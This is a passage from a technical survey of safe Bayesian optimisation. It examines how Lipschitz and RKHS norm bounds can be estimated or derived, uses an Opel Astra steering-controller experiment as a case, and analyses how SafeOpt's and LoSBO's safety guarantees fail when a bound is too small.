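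Suppose a function f is tested at a fixed list of inputs, and a second function is identical to f except for a narrow spike between two neighbouring inputs. Both functions have the same values at every tested input, so their measurements have the same distribution, and any procedure reports the same bounds equally often for both. If a procedure reports a bound below 1,000 on the Lipschitz constant of f in 95 per cent of data sets, it does the same for the function with the spike. If the spike is steeper than 1,000, the procedure is wrong about that function at least 95 per cent of the time. When the test inputs are random, the spike can be so narrow that a test almost never lands on it.

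An upper limit therefore requires an assumption that excludes such spikes, for example a known limit on the second derivative. But the user then has the same problem, because they must know how fast the slope can change instead of how fast the score can change.

A lower confidence limit is possible, and Keslin constructs one despite the word "upper" in the title. The setting is a simulation that gives a normally distributed result at each input x_i. One runs it n_i times there, with n_i greater than 3, and computes the average ȳ_i and the standard deviation s_i. For a candidate function φ, the misfit is

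Σ_i √n_i · |φ(x_i) − ȳ_i| / s_i.

The true function's misfit has a known distribution, so one can find a cutoff that it exceeds with probability α. The lower limit is the smallest λ for which some function with a Lipschitz constant of at most λ has a misfit within the cutoff. The true function has Lipschitz constant L\*, and its misfit is within the cutoff with probability 1 − α, so the lower limit is at most L\* with at least that probability.

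Keslin argues that the bound approaches L\* as the number of tested inputs grows, provided the inputs are drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution. A function that is not steep enough must then differ from the true one in some region that continues to be sampled, so its misfit eventually becomes too large. The argument fails if the distribution assigns zero probability to the steep region, because a flatter function can match the true one everywhere else.

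Keslin also suggests estimating L\* with the lower limit and choosing a large α to raise it, so that it becomes a kind of upper bound. This has little value for safety. As α approaches 1, the cutoff shrinks to zero and the candidate function has to pass through all the averages. The limit then becomes the largest slope between averages, which exceeds L\* only when noise inflates it. With more runs at each input, the averages approach the true scores and this excess disappears.

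### Data from safe inputs only

In safe optimisation, the algorithm can measure only at inputs it has already certified as safe. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies the same restriction in reinforcement learning. It calls the set of situations and actions known to be safe the feasible zone. A larger zone yields more data and thus a better model, which in turn allows a larger zone. But Yang, Zheng and Li prove that the zone can grow beyond its current limit only if data from inside it reduce the uncertainty outside it, which requires a continuity assumption. Their method uses Lipschitz continuity.

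If the algorithm estimates L from the data it collects, the safety argument becomes circular. The algorithm needs L to decide whether it may test outside the safe set, but it can only find out whether L is valid there by testing there.

In the example function, suppose the user knows from earlier work that the seven grid inputs from 0 to 0.30 are safe and has tested them all without noise. All seven scores are 1, so the largest observed slope is 0. With L = 0 the cone is flat, and SafeOpt would certify the whole domain, including the unsafe inputs from 0.55 to 0.65. Doubling the estimate or fitting a distribution to the slopes would not help, because every observed slope is 0.

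Noise can hide this problem. If errors are at most 0.1 and neighbouring inputs are 0.05 apart, two readings on the plateau can differ by up to 0.2. Noise can therefore produce an apparent slope of at most 4, which is below the true constant of 5. If the errors are uniformly distributed, the largest apparent slope among seven readings is typically about 2.6. This figure would be the same if the function fell by 50 points per unit after 0.30, because it depends only on the noise and the spacing.

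Better estimators remove even this accidental margin. The noise-corrected formula gives exactly 0, since no two readings can differ by more than 2E. A least-squares line through the seven readings has a slope with a standard error of about 0.22, so it will usually be close to 0 as well. More data would bring the estimate closer to the slope of the plateau, but that slope doesn't determine how far the algorithm can safely step beyond the plateau.

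The best argument for learning L is that a function must fall through the safe scores above the threshold before it becomes unsafe. In the example, the score falls from 1 to 0 between 0.30 and 0.50, where every input is safe. An algorithm that moved only one grid step beyond its data would test 0.35 next, find a score of 0.75 and learn the true constant before coming near an unsafe input.

This works only if the steps are short enough. From an input with a safety margin m, a step of length s is certain to be safe if s is at most m/L\*, so choosing s requires knowing L\*. A user who allows a step of 0.05 from a score of 1 is still supplying a Lipschitz bound, because the step limit in effect assumes that L\* is at most 20. If the score fell by 25 points per unit after 0.30, the first step would lower it to −0.25.

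The estimate can also be too low when the score falls slowly at first. Suppose the score falls by 1 point per unit between 0.30 and 0.40 and by 20 points per unit after that. Tests up to 0.40 show a slope of 1 and a score of 0.9 at 0.40, which would certify every remaining input as safe. But the score at 0.45 is −0.1, so even the cautious rule of moving one grid step at a time leads to an unsafe test.

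Estimators are more useful when the function can be evaluated anywhere. *Stochastic Sample Approximations* (2025) estimates the local Lipschitz constants of a neural network from non-uniform random samples of its inputs, and its estimates converge to the true values. Evaluating a network does no harm at any input, so the sampler is free to visit the regions where the output changes fastest.

### Growing estimates in ordinary optimisation

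Ahmed and colleagues show that an estimate of L can be useful even if it starts too low. They work on ordinary optimisation without noise, where a test can waste time but not cause damage. L helps their algorithm discard inputs that cannot beat the best score so far. If f(x_i) is a measured score, the score at x is at most

f(x_i) + L · d(x, x_i),

and the algorithm can ignore x if this is below the current best for any tested x_i. If L is too small, the algorithm may wrongly discard the best input.

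They call an estimate harmless if, in the worst case, it does not make the search for the optimum slower than random guessing. Any L above the true constant is harmless, since it discards only inputs that cannot improve the result. Their remedy for an estimate that is too low is to let it grow:

L_t = κ · t · L̂_t,

where L̂_t is the largest observed slope, t is the round number and κ is a constant, which they set to 10. They show that most reasonable growth rates are harmless, and that an estimate would have to grow extremely slowly to do worse than random guessing. In their experiments, adding the estimated bound to Bayesian optimisation never hurt much and sometimes helped a great deal.

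An estimate that becomes valid after finitely many rounds is enough for ordinary optimisation because the algorithm can correct its mistakes. When L_t grows, an input that was wrongly discarded becomes a candidate again, so the algorithm loses only the rounds in between. In safe optimisation, an L that is too low can lead the algorithm to test an unsafe input, and a better estimate later cannot undo that test. A safe search therefore needs a valid bound before it first tests an input outside the seed set.

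The estimate also grows at the wrong time for a safe search. After the seven noise-free tests on the plateau, the formula gives 10 · 7 · 0 = 0, so the algorithm would certify every input. If the eighth test is at 0.35, the largest slope becomes 5 and the estimate rises to 400. Certifying the next grid input would then require a score 20 points above the threshold, although the highest score in the domain is 1.5. A smaller κ would reduce the second estimate but leave the first at zero. In ordinary optimisation, an estimate of 400 is harmless because the algorithm only discards fewer inputs.

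### Estimating the norm during a safe run

The strongest reply to these objections is to estimate the norm bound B, on which the GP's confidence bounds depend, rather than L. *PACSBO*, by Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, estimates an upper bound on the norm from data during the safe search. Its guarantee is "probably approximately correct", a learning-theory term for results that hold approximately and with high probability. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) also estimates the norm during a safe run, with a probabilistic guarantee.

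The norm has the same basic problem as the slope. Among all functions in the RKHS that pass through a set of exact measurements, the GP's noise-free prediction has the smallest norm, which one can calculate as

√( Yᵀ K⁻¹ Y ),

where Y is the list of scores and K the table of kernel values between the tested inputs. The true function also passes through the measurements, so its norm is at least this large. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, confirm that finite data alone can in general only underestimate the norm.

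With a squared exponential kernel, for instance, two exact scores of 1, measured half a length scale apart, give a lower limit of 1.03 on the function's RKHS norm. If a third test one length scale further on gives −1, the limit rises to 2.5. A safe search with a threshold of 0 should never make that third test, so it would have to anticipate the increase without seeing the score.

Any method that gives an upper bound with high probability must therefore assume something about which functions are likely. The noise cannot provide this probability, because the problem remains when there is no noise. The assumption is explicit in the later method by Tokmak and colleagues, which relies on randomly generated functions. It can be a sensible basis for a bound if a user's functions come from a known family, for example because the same type of machine has been tuned many times. It is harder to justify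 for a single unfamiliar machine.

*PACSBO* also treats the norm as a local quantity. A function's norm on a small region is at most its norm on the whole domain, so a local bound can be smaller and allow faster progress. This addresses the complaint that one steep place slows the search everywhere. Tokmak and colleagues demonstrated the method in simulations and on hardware, and report advantages over popular safe algorithms. But the local region has to include the inputs the algorithm is about to certify. In the example function, the Lipschitz constant is 0 on the interval from 0 to 0.30 and 5 on the interval from 0 to 0.35. A local bound is useful only if it holds slightly beyond the data, where the algorithm again depends on the assumption.

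Wenzel and colleagues replace the assumption about likely functions with one about smoothness. For Matérn and similar kernels, they assume that the unknown function is somewhat smoother than membership of the RKHS requires, but the user need not know how much smoother. When one interpolates such a function at a growing number of evenly spread inputs, the norm of the error shrinks at least as fast as a power of the fill distance h, the largest distance from any input in the domain to the nearest tested one. Approximation theorists call this faster convergence superconvergence.

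The first of their two algorithms measures the function on increasingly dense sets of inputs and calculates the squared norm of the interpolating function each time. It then fits the curve

c − a · h^b

to these squared norms and takes √c as the estimate of the true norm. If the squared norms were 60, 80 and 90 at fill distances of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, the curve would be 100 − 100h and the estimate would be 10. The second algorithm aims for an upper bound. It measures how much the interpolating function changes each time the set of inputs becomes denser, fits a rate of decay to these changes and adds up all the changes still to come.

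Both algorithms extrapolate from finitely many measurements, so the first set of inputs must already be dense enough for the fitted trend to continue. A narrow, smooth spike between the inputs would satisfy the smoothness assumption but would not affect the trend until the inputs were dense enough to hit it. The smoothness assumption also excludes some functions that the original assumption allows. Choosing a kernel under which the function has no finite norm is a mistake that is easier to detect, because the calculated norms then keep growing without limit.

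Wenzel and colleagues state that their method requires noise-free and safe access to the function. It suits problems such as approximating a controller that already exists as a computer program, whose output can be calculated at any input. It cannot run during a safe search, because the evenly spread inputs it uses would include unsafe ones. The 2026 paper says its authors knew of no earlier method for estimating the norm from samples that was reliable and had a solid theoretical foundation, although Tokmak also co-wrote *PACSBO*.

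## Where a bound can come from before the first experiment

A safe search needs a valid L before it tests anything outside the seed set. Safe data cannot provide one, so the user has to derive it from prior knowledge. The literature suggests using the kernel, the physics of the machine, or simulation combined with expert judgement. None of these requires an unsafe test on the real system, but each depends on a further assumption.

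### The kernel and the norm bound

A user who has chosen a kernel and a norm bound B has already implied a slope limit. In an RKHS, the value f(x) equals the inner product of f with k(·, x), the copy of the kernel centred at x. Therefore

f(x) − f(x′) = ⟨f, k(·, x) − k(·, x′)⟩.

An inner product is never larger than the product of the two norms (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖k(·, x) − k(·, x′)‖ ≤ B · d_k(x, x′),

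where

d_k(x, x′) = √( k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′) ).

This last formula is the norm of a sum of two kernel copies with weights 1 and −1. The quantity d_k is known as the kernel metric. For the squared exponential kernel with unit variance and two inputs at distance r,

d_k = √( 2 − 2 exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)) ) ≤ r/ℓ,

because 1 − exp(−u) is never more than u. It follows that L = B/ℓ is a valid Lipschitz bound.

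The test functions of Fiedler and colleagues have norm 10 and a length scale of 0.2/√2, or about 0.14, which gives L ≈ 71. No smaller L is valid for every function of norm 10, since the function 10 · (x/ℓ) · exp(−x²/(2ℓ²)) has that norm and a slope of 71 at x = 0. With L = 71, if the lower bound at an input is 1 point above the threshold, only inputs within 0.014 units of it can be certified as safe.

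*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) puts the kernel metric directly into SafeOpt's certification rule, replacing L · d with B · d_k. The metric is tighter than r/ℓ because it levels off. At three length scales, it is 1.41 instead of 3. In the earlier example with one test score of 2 and B = 2, the slope limit from the kernel certified inputs up to 0.89 length scales away, and the kernel metric extends this to 1.00. The metric also works for kernels such as exp(−r/ℓ), whose RKHS includes functions that are infinitely steep at a point and so have no Lipschitz constant. But Tokmak and colleagues assume the user knows the norm.

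The derivation therefore only replaces the problem of specifying L with that of specifying B. A user who enters B = 2.5 for a function of norm 10 gets L ≈ 18, although the function's slope may be as large as 71. If the assumed length scale is also twice the true one, L drops to 9.

A Lipschitz bound does not imply a norm bound. A tent-shaped function that rises and falls at 1 point per unit has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but no finite norm under a squared exponential kernel. Assuming a known L is therefore weaker than assuming the right kernel and a valid B. This supports Fiedler and colleagues' decision to base safety on L, but the user still has to find a value for L.

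### Slopes of functions drawn from a GP

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, do without B. They assume that the unknown function is a random draw from a GP with a known kernel. The slope of such a function is itself a GP if the kernel is smooth enough, and known results about the maximum of a GP then limit how steep the function can be. With one input variable, the following L is valid with probability at least 1 − δ_L:

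L = s · √(2 ln(2/δ_L)) + 12√6 · max( s, √(w·M) ).

Here s is the largest standard deviation of the slope, w is the width of the domain, and M is the Lipschitz constant of the slope's kernel. All three follow from the kernel and the domain, so the user needs no measurements. The formulas in Kübler (2026), *Bayesian Optimization on the Equilibrium Manifold*, give s as 1/ℓ and M as about 1.38/ℓ³ for a squared exponential kernel with unit variance and lengthscale ℓ.

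With the same length scale of 0.14, a domain from 0 to 1 and δ_L = 0.01, the formula gives L ≈ 670. Lowering δ_L to one in a million raises this only to about 690. Both values are much larger than necessary. Rice's formula, which gives the expected number of times a random curve crosses a given level, shows that the steepest slope of such a function stays below about 25 with 99 per cent probability.

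The slack does little harm in the use for which Lederer and colleagues designed the theorem. They bound the GP's error on a grid of inputs and use L to cover the gaps. A larger L requires a finer grid, but their scaling factor grows only with the logarithm of the number of grid points. Kübler uses the theorem in a similar way to check whether an economic model has more than one equilibrium. The Lipschitz bounds for the three inputs were 606, 872 and 140, and Kübler could still conclude that the equilibrium was unique with a probability of 0.941. A safe search, by contrast, divides its safety margin by L to get the step it can take. With L = 670, a margin of 1 point allows a step of 0.0015, about a tenth of what the norm bound of 10 allowed.

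The 99 per cent refers to functions drawn from the GP, not to one fixed function, and a tighter version of the theorem would not solve this more basic problem. The figure applies to an engineer's machine only if the GP fairly describes what the engineer knows about the machine, including how likely a steep region is.

SafeOpt's guarantee covers the function of norm 10 with a slope of 71 if B is 10. A GP with the same kernel would produce a slope that steep with a probability below 10⁻²⁰. The tighter limit of 25 covers 99 per cent of the GP's draws but is invalid for this function. The loose limit of 670 covers it, but not the steepest function of norm 100.

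No finite L covers every draw, either. A referee's review of the paper by Lederer and colleagues, published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019), notes that the Lipschitz constant of a GP is usually not a bounded random variable. This theorem therefore cannot provide the deterministic safety sought in LoSBO.

The kernel also has to be right. In *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021) note that error bounds of this kind usually assume known kernel parameters, which users generally do not have. Their bounds instead cover a region of plausible parameters. Doing the same for the slope limit would make it much larger, because allowing for a length scale a quarter as long as the best guess multiplies the dominant term of the formula by eight.

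A quicker method is to fit a GP and take the steepest slope of its prediction as the bound. Lederer and colleagues warn that this underestimates the slopes of functions that are possible under the GP, because it ignores the uncertainty around the prediction. In *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization*, Kinnunen, Mikkola and colleagues (2026) considered adding smoothness assumptions to a method for finding designs robust to small changes. They decided against it because such assumptions are hard to specify correctly and brought little benefit in their tests.

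### Deriving a slope limit from physics

Lederer and colleagues write that prior bounds on the Lipschitz constant are often available for control systems, for instance from simplified first-order physical models. Fiedler and colleagues also name physical knowledge as a source. Neither paper gives a worked example, but simple cases show what deriving a bound involves.

For example, an engineer may need to keep an oven's steady temperature below a limit. At a steady temperature, the heating power equals the heat lost to the room. If each extra degree adds at least 5 watts to the loss, each extra watt of heating raises the temperature by at most 0.2 degrees, so L = 0.2 degrees per watt. The engineer can measure the loss by letting the oven cool from a safe temperature. The bound also holds at higher, untested temperatures, because radiation makes the oven lose more heat per degree as it gets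 hotter. Safe data alone could not show that the untested region is no steeper than the tested one.

Controller gains are harder. Suppose a machine's deviation z from its target grows by itself at rate a, while a controller of gain k pushes it back:

dz/dt = (a − k) · z.

If the deviation starts at 1 and k is larger than a, the total deviation over a long run is 1/(k − a). Taking its negative as the score gives

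f(k) = −1/(k − a), with slope 1/(k − a)² = f(k)².

As k approaches a, the slope grows without limit, so f has no Lipschitz constant on a domain that reaches a. But the cone step only requires a bound on how fast the score falls before it reaches the threshold. If h is −2, every safe gain has a score between −2 and 0 and therefore a slope of at most 4. An algorithm using L = 4 will never certify an unsafe gain, and the user does not need to know a.

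This derivation depends entirely on the form of the equation. In the model, the score improves with every increase in k. But if a real actuator responds with a delay, a high enough gain makes the machine oscillate and eventually diverge, and the score may then fall much faster than 4 points per unit. A user who trusts the simple model would have no warning of this second unsafe region. The derived limit becomes less useful as the score depends more on effects that the model leaves out.

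Sensitivity analysis calculates how much a model's output changes when a parameter changes slightly. It works on models too complicated for a formula, but it gives the slope at one setting, not the maximum. In the example with a = 1, the slope at k = 3 is 0.25, a sixteenth of the bound needed for safety. The user would have to repeat the analysis across the domain, including near the unsafe settings, and trust the model there too.

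### What a simulation has to get right

A user can run a simulator at unsafe settings, where the score is often steepest, and so avoid the circularity of learning L from safe data. A finite grid of simulated runs can still miss the steepest slope, but the user can refine the grid as computing time allows.

The remaining difficulty is the gap between simulator and machine. If the real score is the simulated score plus an error e, then

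L\*(real) ≤ L\*(simulated) + L\*(e).

The error's slope matters here, and it can be large even when the error is small. An error that rises from −0.01 to +0.01 over a hundredth of the parameter range has a slope of 2. A constant error, however large, has a slope of 0 and leaves L\* unchanged.

Checking a few simulated scores against safe runs on the machine therefore does little to confirm L. A user who knew that the simulated score was within 0.01 of the real one everywhere would not need L, because every setting with a simulated score at least 0.01 above the threshold would be safe. A simulator is a useful source of L when its slopes are accurate even though its scores are not. This may be plausible if the error comes from a wrongly calibrated sensor, but is less so if the simulator omits a delay or friction effect that only matters at some settings.

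### Tuning a car's steering controller

In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) report the first use of a LoSBO-type algorithm on a real machine. They tuned the steering controller of a self-driving Opel Astra. The controller has three adjustable parameters, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. The car followed a planned path around a closed test track with two straights and two turns, driving at about 55 km/h on the straights and more slowly in the turns. A separate controller handled the speed.

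The performance score penalises the average distance from the path, the average error in direction and the largest distance from the path. Two further functions describe safety:

- g₁ is 2 m minus the largest distance from the path, so that the car stays on the track;
- g₂ is 0.2 rad/s minus the highest yaw rate (the speed at which the car turns about its vertical axis) after an artificial disturbance.

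Both constraint values must be at least 0. For the second, the researchers add a false offset of 1 m to the measured position while the car drives along the longest straight, to imitate a gust of side wind. Some settings that follow the path closely through the turns make the car oscillate after such a disturbance, and the first constraint alone would not detect them.

Their algorithm, MCLoSBO, extends LoSBO to several constraints. Each constraint has its own Lipschitz bound and noise bound, and a new setting must pass the cone test for all of them. The printed formula uses the latest reading as the cone's height at every safe setting, which would be unsound, but the proof uses that reading only at the setting where it was measured. As in LoSBO, the GP only guides the search, and some versions refit its kernel during the run. The car did not stop between laps. The algorithm chose the next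 setting during the current lap and used only completed laps to decide which settings were safe.

For the simulations, Menn and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constants from a grid of points and domain knowledge. For the car, they relied on expert knowledge and what they had learned from the simulations. They do not explain how they derived the numbers from these sources. They list a noise bound of 0.1 m for one constraint and 0.1 rad/s for the other.

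Because neither a distance nor the size of a yaw rate can be negative, a reading of g₁ is at most 2 and a reading of g₂ at most 0.2. For the second constraint in the simulations, this limits the step to

(0.2 − 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.03

of the parameter range. The table gives the corresponding figures for the vehicle, assuming the same noise bounds.

| Experiment | L for track error | L for yaw rate | Largest step allowed by track error | Largest step allowed by yaw rate |
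|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 10 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Vehicle, one parameter | 4 | 1.5 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Vehicle, three parameters | 10 | 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The actual steps must have been shorter, because the car has to turn to correct the false offset. Once the measured yaw rate reaches 0.1 rad/s, half the permitted value, the rule certifies no new setting.

In simulation, the researchers tuned one, two and three parameters, with 100 runs for each version of the algorithm. MCLoSBO violated no constraint and performed about as well as SafeOpt-MC, and better with two or three parameters when it chose settings during the laps.

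On the vehicle, they first tuned one parameter for 15 iterations from a cautious starting value. The best setting scored 70 per cent better than the first and lay close to the edge of the safe set. They then tuned all three parameters, starting from a reasonable setting found in this run, and improved the score by about another 28 per cent in 13 iterations. No violation occurred in either run.

### Whether the car's Lipschitz bounds were valid

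The experiment shows that engineers can choose values of L that permit a useful search on real hardware. That answers the worry that any L large enough to be safe would keep the search from leaving the seed. But the absence of violations is only weak evidence that the chosen values were valid.

SafeOpt-MC also had no violations in the simulations, although its safety depends on GP bounds that Menn and colleagues regard as unjustified in practice. The task was evidently easy enough for a method to stay safe without valid assumptions. The vehicle runs included only 28 iterations. Even if these had been independent trials, each with a 10 per cent chance of a violation, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none.

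The yaw-rate constraint also protected the car from errors in the other bound, because it kept every new setting within 0.07 of one already tested. If the largest track error at the tested setting was 1 m, g₁ would have had to fall by 15 m per unit of the parameter range to reach the limit within that distance. The first vehicle run assumed an L of 4, so g₁ could have fallen almost four times as fast as assumed without reaching the limit.

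The noise bound also gave the yaw-rate constraint a safety margin. Suppose the highest yaw rate in a lap is 0.05 rad/s, which gives a g₂ reading of 0.15. With E = 0.1 and L = 1.5, the algorithm may move 0.033. If the actual measurement error is at most 0.01, the true value of g₂ is at least 0.14, and the step could violate the constraint only if the slope exceeded 4.2. The step would therefore be safe even if L were too small by a factor of 2.8.

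Communication errors in the vehicle runs also sent some wrong readings to the optimiser, and the researchers recovered the correct values from the logs only afterwards. They conclude that the method was robust to false measurements. But the guarantee requires every error to stay within E, and a transmission error can exceed E. If one of these readings was too high by more than E, the theorem did not cover the steps that followed from it, and the car stayed safe for other reasons. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* objects to LoSBO partly because the user does not know the noise bound either, and this incident lends some support to that objection.

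The L of 1.5 for the yaw rate is the hardest to reconcile with the other values. In simulation, the researchers used 3 for the same constraint and the same rescaled parameters. A smaller value can be right when only one parameter varies, because the function may be steeper in the other directions. But when they moved to three parameters on the vehicle, they raised the L for track error from 4 to 10 and left the L for yaw rate at 1.5. This is valid only if the yaw-rate constraint's steepest slope, with all three parameters varying, is at most 1.5, half the value assumed in simulation. The simulation value may have been higher than necessary, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

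The recorded laps could have provided a partial check, since a noise-corrected slope above 1.5 between any two settings would have shown that L was invalid. Menn and colleagues do not report this check. With E = 0.1 it would have had little power, because the correction subtracts 0.2 from the difference between two readings, and readings of g₂ at safe settings can hardly differ by more than that.

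## What is lost when the bound is too small

The steering experiment ended without a violation, although one of its Lipschitz bounds may have been too small. A bound below L\* voids the safety guarantee but does not make every step unsafe. The harm depends on how far the bound is below L\* and on the safety margins at the inputs the algorithm steps from.

### The line of the proof that fails

When an input x certifies another input x′ in SafeOpt, the first two steps of the safety proof hold for any L, because they use only the certification rule and the confidence bounds. To conclude that x′ is safe, the proof also needs

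f(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≤ f(x′).

This line is true only if the score falls no faster than L between the two inputs. If L is below L\*, this condition fails for at least one pair of inputs, and the true score may be below the threshold when SafeOpt steps from one to the other.

LoSBO's proof fails at the same step. A reading y minus the noise bound E is still a correct lower limit on the score at the tested input, whatever L is, but the cone that starts from this limit no longer stays below the function.

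### How far below the threshold a certified input can lie

A short derivation from the certification rule gives the worst case. Suppose the confidence bounds hold and a safe input x_s certifies x′. The rule limits the distance between them:

d(x_s, x′) ≤ (l_t(x_s) − h) / L.

The true function falls by at most L\* per unit of distance, so

f(x′) ≥ l_t(x_s) − L\* · d(x_s, x′) ≥ l_t(x_s) − (L\*/L) · (l_t(x_s) − h).

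Rearranging gives a limit on the shortfall, the amount by which x′ can miss the threshold:

h − f(x′) ≤ (L\*/L − 1) · (l_t(x_s) − h).

LoSBO uses y − E in place of l_t(x_s). The shortfall is at most a tenth of the margin at the supporting input if L\* is 1.1 times L, but it can be as large as the whole margin if L\* is twice L. In the pendulum example from the introduction, L is 4, the true constant is 8 and the margin is 2 points, so the shortfall can also be as large as 2 points.

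The margin grows as the search finds better inputs, and the possible shortfall grows with it. A user who starts from a mediocre seed may therefore see no harm from too small an L in the first rounds, but a serious violation later, when the algorithm takes longer steps from higher-scoring inputs.

For the Opel Astra, readings of the yaw-rate constraint could not exceed 0.2 rad/s and E was 0.1, so the margin was never above 0.1. If the true constant was 3 instead of the assumed 1.5, a certified setting could have exceeded the limit of 0.2 rad/s by at most 0.1, provided no measurement error exceeded E. An engineer can judge whether a yaw rate of 0.3 rad/s would have been dangerous. Since L\* is unknown, the formula cannot give the actual risk, but it shows how wrong L would have to be to allow a violation of a given size.

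The same steps also give a limit in terms of distance:

h − f(x′) ≤ (L\* − L) · d(x_s, x′).

A user who caps the step length therefore limits the damage from a wrong L, even if the scores are high.

### Unsafe inputs certify nothing, but they stay in the safe set

While the confidence bounds hold, errors do not compound from step to step, because an unsafe input cannot certify another input. If x is truly unsafe, then l_t(x) ≤ f(x) < h, so l_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) is below h for every x′. In LoSBO, a reading at an unsafe input is below h + E, so it cannot certify anything either. Every certified input outside the seed set is therefore certified by a truly safe one, and the same limit on the shortfall applies throughout the run.

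This derivation limits the depth of violations but not their number. The algorithm can certify many unsafe inputs from one safe input, and it can reach new safe regions that lie next to further unsafe inputs.

Since SafeOpt's safe set never shrinks, an input stays certified even after a bad measurement there. The same is true of LoSBO.

When a single function gives both score and safety, SafeOpt stops testing an input x′ once its upper bound u_t(x′) falls below h. At that point x′ cannot be an expander, and it cannot be a possible maximiser because the lower bound at every seed is at least h. Before then, SafeOpt may test x′ several times, because a single low reading could be due to noise. It may also go on to test unsafe neighbours whose upper bounds are still above h.

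The version for several safety functions lacks this protection. Its rule for selecting possible maximisers does not use the current safety bounds, so a setting with excellent performance can remain a candidate even after the model has shown it to be unsafe. The algorithm will then test it again if its confidence interval is the widest. High-performing settings can be dangerous in practice. When Berkenkamp and colleagues used performance as the only safety criterion for a nonlinear quadrotor controller, the search moved towards aggressive settings that changed the quadrotor's position quickly but amplified measurement noise. They aborted the experiment after a serious crash.

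### The example function with L = 2

In the earlier example, the score has a plateau at 1 for inputs from 0 to 0.30, an unsafe dip around 0.60 and its maximum at input 1. The true Lipschitz constant is 5, the safety threshold is 0, the grid spacing is 0.05 and the accuracy is ε = 0.1.

With L = 2, an input that scores 1 can certify others up to (1 − 0.1)/2 = 0.45 away. The seed at 0 certifies everything up to 0.45, and the input 0.30 then certifies everything up to 0.75. This includes 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, whose true scores are −0.25, −0.5 and −0.25. These three inputs cannot certify anything, but the search can continue from 0.75, which is on the far side of the dip and scores 0.25. It certifies 0.80, and 0.80 certifies everything up to 1, where the score is 1.5.

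| L | Farthest input certified | Unsafe inputs certified | Best certified score | Largest actual shortfall | Limit on the shortfall if l_t(x_s) = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | none | 1 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.55 and 0.60 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.35 |

An L of 4 is invalid but does no harm here, because the algorithm could certify 0.55 only if its lower bound at the input 0.30 were 1, equal to the true score. With L = 3, the user takes the full risk and gains nothing, because the cone ends inside the dip. The limit from the formula is nearly exact in this case, since the function falls at its steepest rate all the way from 0.30 to 0.60. For L = 2, the limit is too pessimistic, because the function turns upwards at 0.60.

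The last row shows why a comparison that reported only final performance would favour the invalid bound, L = 2. On the performance scale that Fiedler and colleagues use, the search with the correct constant can reach only 67 per cent, while the search with L = 2 can reach 100 per cent.

A single run might not reveal the danger either. SafeOpt tests the candidate with the widest confidence interval, which is often the one farthest from the data. After testing the plateau, it might choose 0.75, find a safe score and continue to 1 without testing the dip. The user would see a run with no violations and the best possible result. With a different kernel or different noise, the same L could lead to a test at 0.60.

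### The half of Theorem 1 that survives

Theorem 1 guarantees both safety and near-optimality, and a wrong L affects the two guarantees differently. The proof by Berkenkamp and colleagues uses the Lipschitz continuity of the true function in only one lemma, which shows that every certified input is safe. The lemmas that lead to near-optimality use the confidence bounds and the reachability operator, which contains the user-supplied L.

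The argument that SafeOpt keeps adding inputs until it has covered the whole reachable set does not depend on those inputs being safe or on the function satisfying the Lipschitz bound.

The near-optimality part of the theorem therefore still holds for the reachable set built with the wrong L. That set contains the reachable set for any valid L, and it may also contain unsafe inputs. In the example, the set for L = 2 is the whole domain, so the theorem guarantees that SafeOpt eventually recommends an input with a score of at least 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4. Only the input 1 scores that high. The number of tests in the guarantee rises from about 2,080 for L = 5 to about 3,810 for L = 2, under the same assumptions, because the algorithm has more inputs to explore.

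Berkenkamp and colleagues describe the reachable set as the best one can do without violating the constraints. If L is wrong, the reachable set no longer has this meaning. The proof also assumes that every test returns a reading and that another test can follow. If a test in the dip destroys the machine, a guarantee about results thousands of tests later is of no use.

When score and safety are the same function, SafeOpt's recommendation is safe even if L is wrong, as long as the confidence bounds hold. SafeOpt recommends the input with the highest lower bound, which is at least as high as the lower bound at a seed and therefore at least h. The harm therefore occurs during the search. When the safety functions are separate, the algorithm recommends the certified input with the highest lower bound on performance, and that input may be unsafe. A user can guard against this by checking that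 the GP's lower bound on each safety function is above its threshold at the recommended input.

### How a wrong B or scaling factor differs

If B or the scaling factor β_t is too small, the confidence bounds can fail. This invalidates l_t(x) ≤ f(x), an earlier step in the safety proof. It affects more of SafeOpt's theory than a wrong L does, because the theorem's near-optimality guarantee also depends on the bounds and fails with them. SafeOpt may discard the best input because its upper bound is too low, or recommend a poor one because its lower bound is too high.

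The argument that errors do not spread also fails, because an unsafe input whose lower bound is wrongly above h can certify other inputs as safe, and these can certify more if their bounds are also wrong. Because each new interval is intersected with the earlier ones, the error remains for the rest of the run.

| Number that is too small | SafeOpt: safety | SafeOpt: near-optimality | LoSBO: safety |
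|---|---|---|---|
| L | not guaranteed | guaranteed, for a reachable set that may include unsafe inputs | not guaranteed |
| B or β_t | not guaranteed | not guaranteed | guaranteed |
| Noise limit (R or E) | not guaranteed | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |

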